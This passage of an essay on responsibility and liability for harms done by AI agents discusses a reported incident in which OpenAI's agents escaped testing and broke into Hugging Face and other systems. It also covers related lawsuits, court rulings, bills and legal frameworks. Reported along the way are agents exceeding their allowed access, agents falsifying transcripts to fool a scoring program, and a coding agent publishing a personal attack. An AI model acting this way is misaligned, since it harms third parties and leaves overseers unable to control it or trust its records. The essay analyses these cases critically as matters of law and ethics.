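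They rarely say that the agents were responsible. Delangue wants to hold companies accountable. METR's investigators didn't name a culprit, and they couldn't properly have looked for one at OpenAI, because the company's safeguards and handling of the incident were outside the scope of their work. LASST combines the two ways of speaking most openly. Lotz (2026), in *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*, reports that LASST alleges the agents "knowingly" got into Hugging Face's systems without permission and says OpenAI is responsible for what they did.

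California's lawyers write of "OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face" and dismiss talk of "rogue" AI as science fiction. Stephanie Nguyen, Erie Meyer and their co-authors go further, arguing that a model's outputs reflect no intent or knowledge of its own and simply result from human decisions. They want investigators to start with what managers decided and when, because they think starting with why the model misbehaved will help the company build its defence.

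That is good advice about where to begin, but it doesn't depend on their claim about intent. Suppose a zoo leaves a gate open and a tiger kills a visitor. We can say that the tiger was hunting, and study what made it attack, without excusing the zoo. A keeper who knows that tigers hunt has more reason to check the gate. Similarly, evidence that OpenAI's agents pursued goals persistently makes the decision to resume testing on 7 July look worse. The law professor Gabriel Weil makes a similar comparison when he argues that AI developers should be liable as keepers of wild animals are.

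Descriptions of motives can still mislead readers who don't make this distinction. Johannes Klingebiel, a media researcher quoted in Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?*, thinks the companies' first announcements had this effect. He summarises their message as "it went rogue, so it's not us to blame, it's the model." Joo found only weak evidence that blame shifts in this way. Any such shift clearly has limits, since the states and LASST all directed their demands at OpenAI despite months of headlines about rogue agents.

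### "We didn't tell the AI to do that"

OpenAI has come close to offering its agents' autonomy as an excuse. It wrote that such agents can take "dangerous actions that no human directed", and its technical report called their actions unintended. But it also described warnings it had missed and safeguards it had lacked, and it said that companies must keep their systems under human control. When California sued, OpenAI's spokesperson said that the state was singling out the company over a problem that every major AI developer has found, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. He didn't argue that the agents had acted by themselves.

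Neither reply is much of a defence. The lack of intent answers a charge of malice, and may be why Delangue was so forgiving, but it doesn't answer a charge of carelessness. In the same way, ignorance wouldn't excuse John if he had ignored the warning sign. Anthropic has reported that three of its models broke into other organisations' websites during tests, so OpenAI's problem is evidently not unique. But if developers know that their agents may do this, they have a reason to guard against it.

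OpenAI's best excuse would be that it couldn't have foreseen what happened. This looked fairly plausible in late July, when *When rogue AI launches a cyberattack, who is legally responsible?*, a Straits Times news report, described the escape as something the developers hadn't anticipated. The August findings weakened it by showing that agents had already reached the internet and broken into OpenAI's own infrastructure. OpenAI may not have expected an attack on Hugging Face in particular, but Lauwaert and Oimann would reply that it is enough to foresee the kind of harm, and OpenAI had seen that kind of harm internally by 7 July. This judgement may partly be hindsight, since a large company receives many alerts that lead to nothing, but staff had traced these alerts to the agents before the tests resumed.

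The legal scholar Ryan Calo points out that OpenAI might be able to use the excuse that nothing like this had happened before, but the next company to face such a lawsuit won't.

Weil's *Who should be responsible for OpenAI's hack of Hugging Face?* explains how the AI's autonomy may still help OpenAI avoid liability. If a human employee had broken into Hugging Face to cheat on an internal exercise, OpenAI would be liable even if it had hired, trained and instructed him carefully. The law doesn't treat an AI agent as an employee, so a victim would generally have to prove that people at OpenAI were negligent. A California law now prevents defendants from escaping liability by arguing that the AI acted on its own, but that doesn't prove negligence.

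Other companies can use a rogue agent as an excuse too. During the July incident, an agent also got into a customer's application on Modal, a cloud computing company. Modal's chief technology officer said that the customer had left the application open to anyone on the internet, that "the rogue agent" had used it, and that Modal's own platform was never compromised (quoted in Willison, 2026). This may all be true, but the only human party he criticised was the customer, who had been careless and hadn't attacked anyone.

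### Who wrote the record

Nearly everything the public knows about the Hugging Face case comes from OpenAI, Hugging Face and the investigators OpenAI invited, as Stephanie Nguyen and her co-authors point out. The same companies decide which smaller incidents to disclose. OpenAI supplied the figure of more than 80 losses of control, and nobody has independently confirmed how many harmed anyone outside the company.

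METR's investigation was independent in some respects. It took no payment apart from the free computing, and it stands by its conclusions. But its three investigators spent only six days at OpenAI, which chose the period they could examine and could remove any information that wasn't already public. METR says the text notes any other removals that were important to its conclusions. It also admits that it considered whether harsh treatment might discourage companies from inviting investigators in future, and that this affected some of its drafting and redaction decisions.

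The agents had also tampered with some of the evidence. They believed the scoring program would read the transcripts of their work, so they looked for ways to falsify the transcripts. METR found small falsifications in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. The investigators had so much material that they had to leave much of the analysis to other AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. These problems cast little doubt on the main events, which Hugging Face partly reconstructed from its own data. They cast more doubt on conclusions about what a particular agent knew or meant, which depend heavily on what the agent wrote.

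A court could require OpenAI to hand over internal messages that show who knew about the warnings and who decided to resume the tests. Daniel Ho, a Stanford law professor, told Myrow that California's suit might produce a fuller account this way. If OpenAI settles before trial, as Uber did with Herzberg's family, the public may never see that account.

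## How courts and legislatures assign responsibility

Ruth may be able to recover her $1,280 without proving that anyone was to blame. Omar's agent agreed to buy her strawberries for ten weeks. Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026) explains that nearly every American state has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which allows "electronic agents" to make binding contracts even if no human reviews the deal. If a court treats the agreement as Omar's, he has broken it. The usual remedy would be the difference between the price he agreed to pay and the price she got elsewhere, which is $4 a kilo on 320 kilos, or the full $1,280. Omar would end up $960 worse off after subtracting the $320 his agent tried to save him.

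Liability for breach of contract doesn't generally depend on whether Omar meant to break the agreement or could have foreseen that his agent would. Courts can therefore assign it without answering most of the questions that make his moral responsibility hard to judge. Liability is harder to assign when the injured person had no contract, or when a statute requires intent or knowledge.

Omar might try to recover the money from the company that runs the agent, but he may have agreed not to. According to Dickinson Wright, a major AI provider's updated commercial terms make business customers "solely responsible" for its AI's mistakes. Such a term can decide whether Omar or the company ultimately pays, but it wouldn't normally bind Ruth, who never agreed to it. It also puts the cost of broken agreements on the customer, although the company is much better able to prevent them.

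### The chatbot that gave the wrong answer

In November 2022, Jake Moffatt booked a flight with Air Canada after their grandmother died. A chatbot on the airline's website suggested that customers could apply for a reduced bereavement fare afterwards, but employees later told Moffatt that the airline didn't allow this. Moffatt claimed $880, the difference between the two fares, according to Law360 Canada's *Court rejects Air Canada’s ‘remarkable’ denial of liability regarding misinformation*. In February 2024 a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia ordered the airline to pay a total of $812.02.

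Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions", and called this "a remarkable submission" (quoted in Sookman, 2024). It held that the chatbot was just part of the airline's website, and that Air Canada was responsible for everything on the site.

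The tribunal found Air Canada liable for negligent misrepresentation. According to Mondaq, this required that the airline owed Moffatt a duty of care, that its statement was misleading and carelessly made, and that Moffatt relied on the statement and lost money as a result. Air Canada said the correct information was elsewhere on its site, but the tribunal thought it unreasonable to expect customers to check one page against another.

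The carelessness in this case was the airline's, so the tribunal didn't need to decide whether a chatbot can be careless. Lenczner Slaght (2024), a Canadian law firm, notes that apparently nobody presented evidence about how the chatbot worked or who designed it. An airline that could show it had tested its chatbot thoroughly might have a better defence. The decision doesn't bind other courts, though the argument it rejected was so weak that few companies are likely to repeat it in that form.

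### A company as the agent

Lawyers use "agent" for someone who acts on another's behalf and under the other's control. Dickinson Wright reports that the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an influential summary of American law, treats a computer program as an instrument of the person using it, not an agent in this sense. An employer therefore can't claim that its software was acting for its own purposes rather than the employer's, as it sometimes can with an employee.

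The company that sells the software might be an agent, however. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a federal court in California let a job applicant pursue a claim that Workday, which sells hiring software, could be liable for discrimination as the employers' agent. The court did not find that Workday had discriminated.

The "agent" in Mobley's theory is Workday, a company with employees and money. A vendor that screens applicants for an employer may have to follow the same rules against discrimination as the employer's own staff. This is close to giving the vendor a role responsibility, like the gym manager's. The theory doesn't depend on whether the software understands what discrimination is.

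### A third of the fault

Juries can also divide responsibility for an accident between a driver and the maker of a partly automated car. In April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S using Autopilot in Key Largo, Florida. He dropped his phone and bent down to look for it, and the car went through an intersection at about 62 miles an hour. It killed Naibel Benavides, who was 22, and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

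In August 2025 a jury found Tesla 33% responsible, as CBT News' *Judge rejects Tesla’s appeal in $243 million Autopilot fatality case* reports. The jury thought the way Tesla had designed and introduced Autopilot helped make drivers inattentive. It ordered the company to pay $19.5 million to Benavides's estate and $23.1 million to Angulo, according to Autoblog's *Tesla Fails to Overturn $243 Million Verdict in Fatal Autopilot Crash*. Together these sums are 33% of about $129 million, in proportion to Tesla's share of responsibility. McGee had already settled.

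The jury added $200 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish and deter rather than to compensate. Of everything a civil court can order, they come closest to blame. Tesla argued that it wasn't to blame for what a distracted driver did, but the trial judge, Beth Bloom, wrote that the evidence "more than supports" the verdict (Insurance Journal, 2026). Tesla's appeal is pending, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), which has asked the appeals court to throw out the verdict. The Chamber argues that the punitive damages are excessive and that the verdict would require carmakers to adopt features that aren't standard in the industry.

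McGee's conduct resembles that of Rafaela Vasquez, who was looking down when Uber's test car hit Elaine Herzberg. Prosecutors charged only Vasquez, whereas the Florida jury held both McGee and the manufacturer responsible. The comparison isn't exact, since one case was criminal and the other civil, but the Florida verdict shows that a jury can blame a driver without putting all the blame on the driver.

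The jury assigned no percentage of fault to Autopilot itself. Some of Nguyen and colleagues' mock jurors did assign fault to an AI system, and had to reassign it when they learned that the law didn't allow this. Real jurors have to choose among the parties the law recognises from the start. We can't tell from Tesla's 33% share whether the jurors in that case thought the software had done anything wrong, or whether they would have blamed Tesla less if they could have blamed its software.

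### Who visited Amazon?

In August 2026 a federal appeals court had to decide whose act it is when an AI agent shops for a user. Perplexity's web browser, Comet, has an optional agent called the Assistant. If a user asks for something from Amazon, the Assistant takes screenshots of the page on her computer and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions for navigating the site. Amazon had told Perplexity to keep its agents out. Amazon sued under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, and a similar California law. In March a district judge ordered Perplexity to stop while the case went on.

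The federal act applies to "whoever" intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation. Amazon argued that the Assistant acts autonomously, and that its acts are Perplexity's because Perplexity's servers direct it. Perplexity replied that the Assistant has no intent beyond the user's instructions, so any intent is the user's. Neither company suggested that the Assistant might be responsible. John Hinderaker, one of the judges, asked "Does an AI agent ever have intent?" at the June hearing, according to a news report on Stockopedia.

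In *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc*, Judge Milan Smith (2026) wrote that Perplexity's Assistant, however advanced, is "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes". Because only the user's browser communicates with Amazon's servers, he reasoned that it was the user who accessed Amazon's computers, with the Assistant's help. The court concluded that Amazon was unlikely to win its claim against Perplexity and cancelled the order.

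A company's liability under the CFAA depends on how its AI agent is set up. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) notes that a company might be liable if its own servers contacted the website or if it had more control over its agent. Whose servers contact the website is a sensible test for a statute about entering computers, but it is a poor guide to blame. Perplexity could reroute the Assistant's messages through its own servers without changing what the Assistant does, what the user wants or what anyone knows.

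The ruling also concerned only a temporary order, and it leaves Amazon free to make other claims, such as breach of its terms of service. *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (MediaPost, 2026) reports that the appeals court turned down a further request from Amazon in September. Amazon then amended its lawsuit. *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid* (Eslinger, 2026) reports that on 1 December the district court dismissed part of the lawsuit but allowed claims about the Assistant on iPhones and iPads to continue.

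The part about access doesn't help OpenAI much, because no outside user told its agents to break into Hugging Face, but the requirement of intent could. The law firm Shumaker observes that when a statute depends on what someone "knows" or "intends", a court may have to decide whose knowledge and intent to attribute to an agent's acts. If the software can't intend anything and nobody at the company knew what it was doing, a court may find that no one intended the break-in, which would be the legal counterpart of a responsibility gap.

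### Laws that remove excuses

Legislatures can narrow such gaps by changing what a victim has to prove or what a defendant may argue. California's AB 316 does the latter by preventing anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from defending themselves simply by saying that the system acted autonomously (Yao, 2026, *Acting with AI*). A defendant can still argue that it couldn't have foreseen the harm. Since an agent's autonomy is often the reason nobody foresaw what it would do, defendants may still be able to use that autonomy as evidence that the harm was unforeseeable.

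The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, which applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, treats software, including AI systems, as a product. Someone injured by a defective product must prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them, but not that the manufacturer was careless. Courts deciding whether a product is defective must consider its ability to keep learning after it is sold. A manufacturer therefore can't escape liability just by making Matthias's point that a learning machine has changed since it left the factory.

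But the directive covers only certain kinds of damage, such as injury, damage to property and loss of personal data. It doesn't cover purely financial losses like Ruth's. In 2022 the European Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive, which would have let courts presume that a defendant's fault had caused the AI system's output, making it easier to sue. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement.

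US Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy have introduced the AI Agent Accountability Act, Graham (2026) reported on 1 October in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*. The bill would make a developer criminally and civilly liable if it knew, or had reason to know, that its agent could hack, and failed to take reasonable precautions. The "had reason to know" standard would allow liability for a danger the developer never considered, though philosophers still dispute whether someone can be to blame in such a case. Murphy said the bill would force the heads of AI companies to develop responsibly "or face prison time". That threat gives executives a reason to be careful, but nobody knows how to give a model the same reason.

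The bill would also apply to operators who knowingly run an agent that "recklessly causes" hacking damage, in the words of MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*. Recklessness usually means ignoring a risk one is aware of. If the final wording attached it to the agent, courts would have to decide whether software can be aware of a risk, the sort of question the judges in the Amazon case avoided. Hawley's own description, that users would be liable "when they deploy the agents in a reckless way", makes better sense because a court would need to look only at the user's state of mind.

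Congress had not passed the bill by early November, and President Trump has repeatedly rejected further AI regulation. Dickinson Wright reports that Florida's attorney general has already sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, personally.

Senator Mark Warner's AI AGENT Act, introduced in July (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026), is about agents that serve their customers badly. It would create fiduciary duties to consumers, meaning duties to act loyally in their interests, according to Goodman's (2026) *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray into Agentic AI Regulation*, which describes an earlier draft. A shopping agent from Amazon would have to look for the best deal for the customer rather than for Amazon. These duties would not help Ruth, because Omar's agent was, if anything, too loyal to him.

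### A legal framework based on shared plans

Yiheng Yao, at Stanford, uses Bratman's account of shared activity to decide who should pay when a person and an AI agent cause harm together. Yao doesn't think current systems share intentions with people, but users often treat them as partners and stop checking what they do. Bratman's conditions help identify where the apparent partnership broke down.

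Yao's main evidence would be the log, a timestamped record of what the user asked for and what the agent did. A court would ask how the step that caused the harm was connected to the user's goal. Each kind of step has a parallel in existing law about people.

| The harmful step | Yao's example | Parallel in existing law | Who should pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent chose a harmful way to reach the user's goal | An agent asked to arrange meetings at Davos agreed to a sponsorship of about $31,000 | Hiring an independent contractor | Developer or deployer, unless the user approved the step |
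| The user acted on the system's advice | Lawyers filed a brief citing cases that ChatGPT had invented | A professional relying on a consultant | Depends on whether the system made its uncertainty clear |
| The agent replaced the user's goal with another | A companion chatbot drifted into encouraging self-harm | An employee who abandons his work for a "frolic" of his own | Developer |

When the user controls every step, as with a calculator, Yao would leave the case to the ordinary law on defective products. A single incident can also combine steps chosen by a person with steps chosen by the system. In February 2026 a software maintainer reported that a coding agent had published a personal attack on him after he rejected its work. The agent's operator had told it to find bugs and write a blog. The attack seems to have been the agent's own departure from those instructions, though the operator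 had chosen to let it publish without review.

Yao would expect developers to build agents that ask for confirmation before any action that is irreversible, costly, legally significant or likely to affect other people. Developers would also have to show when information is uncertain, check periodically that the agent is still pursuing the user's goal, and keep tamper-evident logs. If Omar's agent had met this standard, it would have asked him before cancelling Ruth's order.

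The parallels with human cases have a serious weakness. They assume a second responsible agent, and whether an AI system could be one is in dispute. If you hire a contractor and he injures someone by working carelessly, you often don't have to pay, but he does. An employee who departs from his work for his own purposes is likewise liable for what he does. An AI agent has no money and no legal existence, so excusing its user would leave no one liable, and Yao assigns the liability to the developer. That may be a good choice, because the developer can build in the confirmations, but the rules about contractors and employees don't justify it by themselves.

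The other difficulty is that logs may be unreliable. OpenAI's agents falsified parts of some transcripts before the attack on Hugging Face, and companies usually control the records of their own systems. Yao suggests that courts should draw conclusions against a company whose logs are missing or selective. This rule would give companies a good reason to keep complete logs, but it wouldn't help a court if a complete log contains false statements.

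Yao's rules might also conflict with contracts. The man whose agent agreed to the Davos sponsorship said he couldn't pay, and eventually paid nearly €4,000 to attend. If he had been bound by the whole agreement, Yao's rules would have let him recover much of the cost from the developer or deployer. But if that company's terms made him "solely responsible", a court would first have had to decide whether to enforce them.

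### Dogs, foxes and wolves

Jordi Weinstock, Joshua Joseph and Jonathan Zittrain, researchers at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, have looked for a model in medieval English law about animals. According to Harvard Magazine's *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?*, they would sort AI systems by how dangerous they are and whether anyone can be held responsible for them.

One proposal compares AI systems to canines, based on their risk and whether anyone owns or controls them. A low-risk system with a clear owner is like a Pomeranian. One example is New York City's business chatbot, which told people that they could serve cheese a rat had nibbled. A system that prioritises emergency patients is like a pit bull, which needs stricter regulation but still has an owner who pays for the harm it causes. An open-source model that thousands of people have copied and changed is like a fox, which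 society mostly tolerates. High-risk systems that nobody controls are like wolves, and governments should keep them away from anything dangerous. Weinstock proposes digital "dog tags" that would identify each agent's owner and permissions.

The tags are the most useful part of the proposal. If a stranger's agent breaks an agreement with Ruth, she can't sue anyone until she knows whose agent it is. Honest owners would be more likely than criminals to tag their agents, so websites would probably have to refuse agents without tags.

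The category of wolves, or ownerless systems, is more troubling. *Harvard Magazine* presents the attack on Hugging Face as one version of the wolf scenario, but OpenAI had made the agents, was running them, and identified them as its own within days. By the researchers' test, the agents were escaped pit bulls. If a dangerous system could become ownerless when a company lost control of it, the company might owe less because it had failed to control the system. Weil's comparison with keepers of wild animals avoids this problem, because a keeper remains liable for a tiger after it escapes.

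### Making AI systems legal persons

For agents that can't be traced to anyone, Weinstock suggests that the law could hold the agents themselves liable, much as it does corporations. In 2017, the European Parliament similarly asked the Commission to consider making the most sophisticated robots "electronic persons", responsible for compensating for the damage they caused. The Commission didn't adopt the proposal.

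The best argument for limited legal personhood is practical. If an artificial agent had its own funds or insurance, a victim could claim against it without first working out which of several companies was at fault. Courts wouldn't need to decide whether the agent understood anything, since a corporation can owe money without having a mind of its own.

But someone has to provide the money, and personhood may let whoever provides it choose how much to risk. Suppose the company behind Omar's agent registered it as a separate legal person with $500 in its account. If Ruth could sue only the agent, she would get $500 of her $1,280. Ordinary companies raise the same problem, and courts sometimes make owners who have abused the arrangement pay. Compulsory insurance would also help. Weinstock also mentions industry-funded insurance pools and government compensation funds, either of which could pay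 victims without making any AI system a legal person.

Some American states have ruled out legal personhood for artificial intelligence. Idaho passed a law denying it in 2022, and Utah passed one in 2024 that stops its courts and agencies from recognising it. Both laws also cover animals and parts of the natural environment, so they aren't judgements about what AI systems in particular can do. A bill introduced in Ohio in 2025 would go further and declare AI systems "nonsentient". That would settle the matter for Ohio law, but it wouldn't be evidence about whether a machine can feel, which is the question that matters to Véliz and Semler.

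### The trust game in court

In the trust game, the first player sent 10, and the agent received 30 and returned nothing. Suppose the first player sues to get her 10 back.

Under the rules in Moffatt's case, she has a claim only if she was told something misleading. If the deployer's website said that its agent always shares the money, the deployer hadn't checked whether this was true, and she relied on it, then the deployer may have to pay her 10. It could not avoid liability by saying that the agent had made the decision.

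Under Yao's framework, the court would start with the log. The customer typed "do well for me", and the agent chose to pursue that goal by keeping everything, which cost a third party money. It didn't ask for confirmation, which points to the developer or the deployer as liable. If the customer had typed "keep everything", she would have chosen the step herself, and the liability would shift towards her. So under the instruction she actually gave, the companies would pay, while the customer, who has the 30, might pay nothing.

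Yao's framework only divides liability for a legal wrong, so the first player must start by showing that keeping the money was one. Courts don't generally enforce a duty to be fair to someone who took a risk by trusting you, so a human who kept the money would probably owe nothing either. If the agent had made a binding promise to return 15, the first player could claim the whole 15.

### What a judgment leaves out

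A company paid Moffatt the $812.02, and the tribunal didn't have to identify a careless employee. Under the European directive, a manufacturer may have to pay for a defect even if nobody has shown that it was careless. Defendants also often settle without admitting wrongdoing, and their insurers may pay. In all these cases the victim gets compensation but may never find out whether anybody deserved blame.

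Even punitive damages show only that a jury condemned what a company did, not that anyone at the company agrees. The company may pay while its lawyers still say the verdict was wrong. In some countries a court can order a defendant to publish an apology, but it can't make the apology sincere. If blame is meant to produce remorse, as Fricker thinks, a judgment against a person may disappoint the victim as much as a judgment against a company.

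Making the agent a legal person wouldn't change this. A court could order payment from the agent's account, and the agent could produce a well-worded apology, but Ruth couldn't tell from either whether it regretted anything. Omar, at least, can feel regret. He could pay her the $1,280 and then phone to say he was sorry, although no court would make him phone. If he asked his agent to send the apology instead, Ruth might reasonably wonder whether he had read it.
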